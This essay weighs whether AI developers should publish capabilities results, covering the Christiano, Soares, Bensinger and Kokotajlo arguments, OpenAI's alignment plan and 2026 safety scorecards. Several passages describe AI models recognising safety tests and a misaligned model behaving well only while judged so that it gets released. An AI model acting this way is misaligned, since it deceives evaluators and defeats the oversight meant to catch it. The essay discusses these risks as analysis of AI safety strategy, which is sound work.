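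Christiano mainly argues that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. A company may not protect a model from theft if it doesn't realise what a thief could do with it, or may rely on a safety test without realising that the model can recognise tests. Governments also react largely to what AI can do. The people advancing the technology already know most of what the models can do from working with them, so publishing it mainly informs everyone else. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of publishing are five to ten times the harms.

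He also thought speeding up AI did less harm than people feared. He guessed that if better AI agents bring progress forward by a day now, later progress will be delayed by about half a day, because people will already have made the easy improvements. He also guessed that a day of technical safety work is worth about twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those guesses, safety researchers lose a day now and regain half a day later that is worth twice as much, so the loss and gain are equal. They gain overall if they regain 0.9 of a day, the top of the range he found plausible, and lose the whole day if they regain nothing.

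Soares would object to counting later days double. If the most important work is serial, a researcher can't make up for a lost day with a more productive half-day later. So the disagreement about publishing is partly the same disagreement as whether to do capabilities work at all.

Christiano also expected AI agents to work mainly through steps that people can follow, which would make progress on agents relatively safe. A critic replied that developers would increasingly train agents on whole tasks by trial and error, and the industry has since moved far in that direction. This weakens Christiano's case for sharing improvements to agents but hardly affects his case for sharing test results. Test results on a model already on sale seem especially safe to share, since rivals can test the model themselves. A result on an unreleased model is much closer to the existence results that Bensinger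 warned about.

However, outsiders have the most reason to want results on unreleased models. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, used to think openness was bad because it would intensify the race. He explains why he changed his mind in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He estimated that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it, and he expected them to hide AGI for longer. Only a few dozen people would then check whether it was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Even if the system did what that group wanted, the group would have extraordinary power.

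He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a company announces its progress, and that China will find out anyway. He points out that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He would keep the models from the public but have companies report what their best internal systems can do and publish their arguments that those systems are safe. He would also have companies give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models.

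A reader objected that these disclosures could still help domestic rivals, because American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The disclosures would show which research directions were working and help companies raise money. That is a real drawback, and Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner. But Bensinger's advice doesn't solve the problem Kokotajlo describes, because a company could follow the advice exactly, continue the research, and build AGI before anyone outside knew it was close.

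A company can avoid the worst effects of both publishing and secrecy by keeping its training methods secret while reporting what its models can do. This would still break Bensinger's rule against publishing existence results. An exception seems worth making for abilities that governments or the public need to prepare for, but much less so for news that a particular line of research is working.

### What happened when companies published less

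Leading developers became more secretive. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. That year Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, suggested to *TIME* that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end. Anthropic said it rarely published capabilities work because it didn't want to speed up progress.

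OpenAI's o1 shows how long such secrecy can last. OpenAI announced it in September 2024 as a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It published graphs showing that performance improved with more training and more time to think, but it hid the model's raw reasoning and said little about the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model about as good as o1, with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a paper describing its training.

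The announcement may have saved DeepSeek some time by telling it what to build, as Brook warned. But DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 in a paper on mathematical reasoning in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, so it was already working along similar lines. Either way, OpenAI's silence kept this kind of recipe from the public for only about four months after the announcement, until another company published one.

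Models with downloadable weights have stayed fairly close to the best closed ones since then. Epoch AI, a research group, at first estimated that the best of them were 3 months behind on average, and later put the average gap at 4 months for the period since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the gap shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

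The figures depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models may therefore be further behind than the public scores suggest. The comparisons also leave out whatever the closed companies have not yet released.

A gap of three or four months between leaders and followers isn't evidence that secrecy doesn't work, because nobody knows what the gap would have been if the leaders had published everything. Followers can catch up by reading papers, hiring people, stealing secrets, training on the answers of closed models, or having the same ideas. We can't tell from the size of the gap how much each contributed.

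Bensinger wants to push back the date when the leading companies reach AGI, which can't be inferred from their three-month lead over their followers. If the leading companies stopped learning from one another's papers, each might progress more slowly, and their followers might slow down just as much. The lead would then stay at three months even though secrecy had delayed AGI.

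## Judging an organisation that builds AGI

In *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, Bensinger reports that Soares thought OpenAI did fairly well compared with its rivals. Soares put it about level with DeepMind, perhaps a little behind Anthropic, and ahead of Google Brain and FAIR. But he also thought that all five did harm overall, because they brought AGI closer and nothing else they did mattered nearly as much.

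The verdicts don't conflict, since the least harmful of several companies can still do harm. Bensinger was wary of ranking the companies at all when everyone seemed to be "on the floor of the logistic success curve". A logistic curve looks like a stretched S, nearly flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. If a project's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x measures how well people run it, then going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the chance from 50% to 73%, but going from x = −8 to x = −7 raises it only from about 0.03% to 0.09%. So if Soares is right that every company is near the bottom, it hardly matters which is best, though it would matter a great deal if they were near the middle.

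### What Soares liked and disliked

Soares liked much of the OpenAI Charter, the company's statement of principles, and saw it as a better sign about the company's culture than Yudkowsky did. He suspected that OpenAI was much better than Google Brain and FAIR at keeping research private and secure. But he worried that he heard more about OpenAI's efforts than DeepMind's only because he spent more time in the San Francisco Bay Area. He was glad that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and others there talked to their critics, and that Holden Karnofsky and Helen Toner, who both worked on AI risk, had served on its board. He also thought OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had made a much clearer effort on alignment than Google Brain or FAIR, though the amount of "real" alignment work was still small.

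Soares's oldest complaint was about OpenAI's founding in 2015. He agreed with Yudkowsky that OpenAI's original aim of "an AGI in every household" had damaged the cooperative mood among researchers who had met in Puerto Rico that year. He treated this as past and preferred to judge the company as it now was. It also bothered him that OpenAI had later shown less interest than he thought it should in the research of Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, that Dario Amodei had left, and that the company had concentrated on using AI to solve alignment.

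Soares still held both views a year later. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he ranked the safety policies that six companies had written for the British government. Anthropic came first and OpenAI a close second, followed at a distance by DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, in that order. He would have given all six an F, though he thought some were much better than others. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, rated OpenAI and Anthropic about equal and persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft. Soares wanted independent actuaries to estimate how much risk each company imposes, since companies will always call themselves careful.

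### What would be good enough

Bensinger gives another reason for OpenAI to stop: it was nowhere near "operational adequacy", the standard that Yudkowsky set for AGI projects. This is a separate test from whether a company does harm. A company could meet the standard and still shorten the timeline. Apart from closure, the standard has five dimensions:

| Dimension | Improving, but inadequate | Adequate |
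|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A contract gives control of the research to staff who understand alignment, and not to the board. | Everyone in charge, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may keep a way to erase the disks in case it suddenly decides to release the AI. |
| Operational security | The company encrypts its work, and staff sign confidentiality agreements. | Major governments can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass screening like that for a government clearance, and the AGI runs in a guarded server room cut off from outside networks. |
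| Commitment to the common good | Leaders openly favour being nice to people and building a good long-term future. | Leaders commit to something like "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Until then, their first priority is not to destroy or damage humanity. |
| Alignment mindset | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. | The project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it. The technical lead has shown an ability to invent deep new safety measures and has almost unlimited influence. |
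| Resources | The project is about as strong as Facebook's lab and can get a year ahead on an unusual goal. | The project is two years ahead of everyone else, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried. |

A project has to be adequate on all six dimensions, and Bensinger said in 2022 that he knew of none that came close. Yudkowsky thought in 2017 that OpenAI did significantly better safety research than DeepMind but was further behind on several dimensions. A reader also pointed out a gap in the standard: researchers can leave even a very secure project and use what they learned to help a competitor or start one. People who left OpenAI had founded Anthropic this way.

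Some of the thresholds depend on forecasts that people can reasonably reject. Yudkowsky asks for a two-year lead because he expects a project to need at least a year to make its AGI safe enough to use. If that took only a month, a much shorter lead would be enough. In 2026 the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them was adequate by his standard.

Soares's demands about the common good also depend on his forecast that the first usable AGI will be weak and hard to control, so its operators would have to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Any major use of AGI would then need their permission, and their values could decide the whole future, so it is reasonable to ask what they think about coherent extrapolated volition. But if several companies reach AGI within months of one another under government supervision, their leaders' philosophy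 matters less and ordinary legal checks matter more.

Judging whether someone has alignment mindset depends on trusting particular people. Yudkowsky argues that somebody without it can't recognise it in others, so a rich person or government starting a new project will almost certainly choose the wrong leaders. In 2017 he said that avoiding this essentially meant trusting him or Soares, though he wouldn't entirely rule out a project with Christiano in technical command. He may have been right about how rare the skill was, but by his own argument most readers couldn't check. By 2022 he and Soares also thought their own past research had failed, so nobody may meet the requirement for a technical lead who has proved able to invent deep alignment measures.

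### Praising a plan they expected to fail

The plan that MIRI praised OpenAI for publishing had three steps. First, people rate a model's answers, and OpenAI trains the model to give answers those people prefer. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 this way, with about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used in pretraining. People preferred the resulting model to one 100 times larger without this training.

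But people can't reliably rate work they don't understand, so the second step is to train models that help them. In one experiment, people found 50% more flaws in a model's summaries when the model also criticised them. The third step is to build a model aligned and capable enough to do most of the alignment research, which people would then review. OpenAI admitted that even the least capable model that could help with this research might be too dangerous.

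Bensinger cited OpenAI's history as evidence that publishing a bad plan helps. Elon Musk and Altman announced a worse plan when they founded the company, researchers argued against it, and the plan changed. He thought things would probably have gone far worse if OpenAI had simply promised to do alignment research. This is only one case, and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to become less open.

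Yudkowsky also challenged readers to write down their own criticisms before he and Soares published theirs, to find out whether the field still needed MIRI to spot the flaws. Jan Leike, one of the plan's three authors and the head of OpenAI's alignment team, thanked the critics, asked for more criticism, and wrote a longer defence. *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* is a response that took about a week to write.

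One reader complained that OpenAI hadn't said how it would notice if its assumptions were wrong, or whether it could hold back the next model until alignment research on the current one had caught up. The reader called the result a plan to make a plan.

Another reader, replying to Rob Bensinger's invitation for comments, argued that training can't select for good values once a model is intelligent enough. A model that wants to be released will behave well whether or not it shares our values, because it knows that people are judging its behaviour. Good behaviour is therefore about equally likely from an aligned model and a misaligned one, so if we thought beforehand that the model had a 1% chance of being aligned, we should still think so after seeing it behave well. The argument is sound if the model can recognise every test and behave perfectly in it. A less capable model will sometimes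 slip up, and OpenAI hoped to get its research help from models like that.

A third objection was that a model able to do alignment research could do capabilities research too. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes Leike's March 2022 admission that such a system might be very similar to one that speeds up AI progress more than alignment. It argues that companies will by default use their research tools to speed up everything, because they have products to sell. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he was optimistic partly because evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it. This is often true of code and proofs, but it's much less clear for an argument that a model isn't deceiving anyone, especially if a similar model wrote the argument.

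MIRI had no alignment plan of its own, but Bensinger thought companies building AGI had a stronger obligation to have one. He recommended that they plan for a "pivotal act", something an AGI could do to stop anyone else from destroying the world. He wanted them to choose whichever act was easiest to align an AGI to perform. One reader thought it was risky to give this advice to people who had already shown bad judgement by working on capabilities.

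OpenAI's plan became more ambitious. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said a new team would try to solve the alignment of superintelligence by mid-2027, using 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Gray thought this was "wildly unrealistic" but praised OpenAI for making a prediction that could turn out wrong. In May 2024 Leike resigned, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team. He moved to Anthropic, where he kept working on using AI for alignment research. Because the goal was public, people could easily see when OpenAI gave up on it. Bensinger didn't mention this benefit of public plans.

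The companies he had challenged also published more. In March 2023, Anthropic set out its *Core Views on AI Safety*, and members of DeepMind's alignment team described the team's strategy. In 2025, DeepMind published a much longer paper on technical AGI safety. By December 2025, twelve companies, including these two, had published policies for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals. In these policies, companies mostly describe what they will do when a model reaches some dangerous level of ability, which is useful but isn't a plan for aligning AGI.

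### Whether the criticism of OpenAI was fair

One commenter welcomed the post because they thought people on LessWrong criticised OpenAI unfairly. In the commenter's view, OpenAI got more criticism than Google Brain, FAIR or start-ups such as Adept and Cohere, even though it did more about the risk and had withheld impressive test results for some of its models. One explanation was that OpenAI talked about alignment, and critics were harsher on a company that shared their concern but departed from their views than on companies that ignored the subject.

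Another reader thought the extra attention was fair. OpenAI was at the cutting edge, and its critics were well placed to scrutinise it because they shared social circles with many of its staff. OpenAI might also have gained some goodwill from the association, as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had before its collapse the previous month. The reader's most serious complaint was that OpenAI made staff sign agreements not to disparage it, so the alignment researchers who had left together couldn't say exactly why. If OpenAI talked only about its successes, people might feel safer than they should.

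In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that departing OpenAI staff had to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreements lasted for life, and even admitting that they existed was a breach. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign when he left. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity, and OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements. Two months later, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

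So the reader was right about the agreements, though this doesn't show why any particular researcher left. The agreements also make Soares's ranking less reliable, since he was judging from outside and some of the people who knew most weren't free to talk.

The first commenter still had a point about other companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores nine leading AI companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. Of the nine, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy, and Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

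### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Yudkowsky's standard is hard to apply from outside, even when a company discloses as much as Anthropic does. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the shares Anthropic has filed to sell to the public would give buyers almost no control. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. A holding company owned by the seven co-founders has a single share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. If most of the founders can't agree, that share follows the public vote. The share disappears if the holding company has fewer than three of the founders left for 90 days.

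This is a safeguard compared with an ordinary public company, because shareholders who want faster releases can't replace the board. It doesn't make the command adequate by Yudkowsky's standard, which depends on what the people in charge understand. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist. They may understand alignment very well, but voting rights aren't evidence of that. And the founders' share protects the public only if the founders have good judgement.

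Operational security is harder still to assess. The Future of Life Institute didn't try to grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. If the allegation is true, OpenAI's security caught this person only after failing to keep them out. Outsiders can't know how many others it missed. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's demand for an isolated server room would rule out any company that sells its most advanced AI over the internet.

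Alignment mindset is partly about who wins arguments inside the company. Yudkowsky wants the best alignment researcher to have almost unlimited influence. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, a power the institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to remove.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also found that OpenAI's record on whistleblowing didn't match its policy. Individual cases can be hard to judge from outside. If a company dismisses a safety researcher for telling an outside evaluator too much, it may be enforcing the kind of secrecy Yudkowsky asks for, or it may be punishing someone for helping an outsider check its safety. An adequate project would need both strict secrecy and staff who feel free to raise the alarm, and each makes the other harder to achieve.

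The institute's scorecard gives both kinds of verdict at once. A panel of seven experts graded the companies against fixed standards in July 2026:

| Company | Overall | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |

The panel's ranking is close to Soares's in 2022, and the panel had far more evidence than he did. But companies that disclose more tend to score better, so some of Anthropic's lead may come from disclosing more.

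The overall grade is an average of six areas, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information partly makes up for its D+ on existential safety. But under Yudkowsky's standard, a project that fails on one dimension is inadequate however well it does on the others. If we judge each company by its worst grade, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI disappears. The panel found that even the top three had no explicit strategy for existential safety, more than three years after MIRI asked for plans. It also criticised all four companies in the table for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

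None of the 37 indicators measures how much a company shortens the time until AGI, which Soares thinks matters most. Anthropic could earn an A in every area while doing more than anyone else to bring AGI closer, and Soares would still want it to stop.
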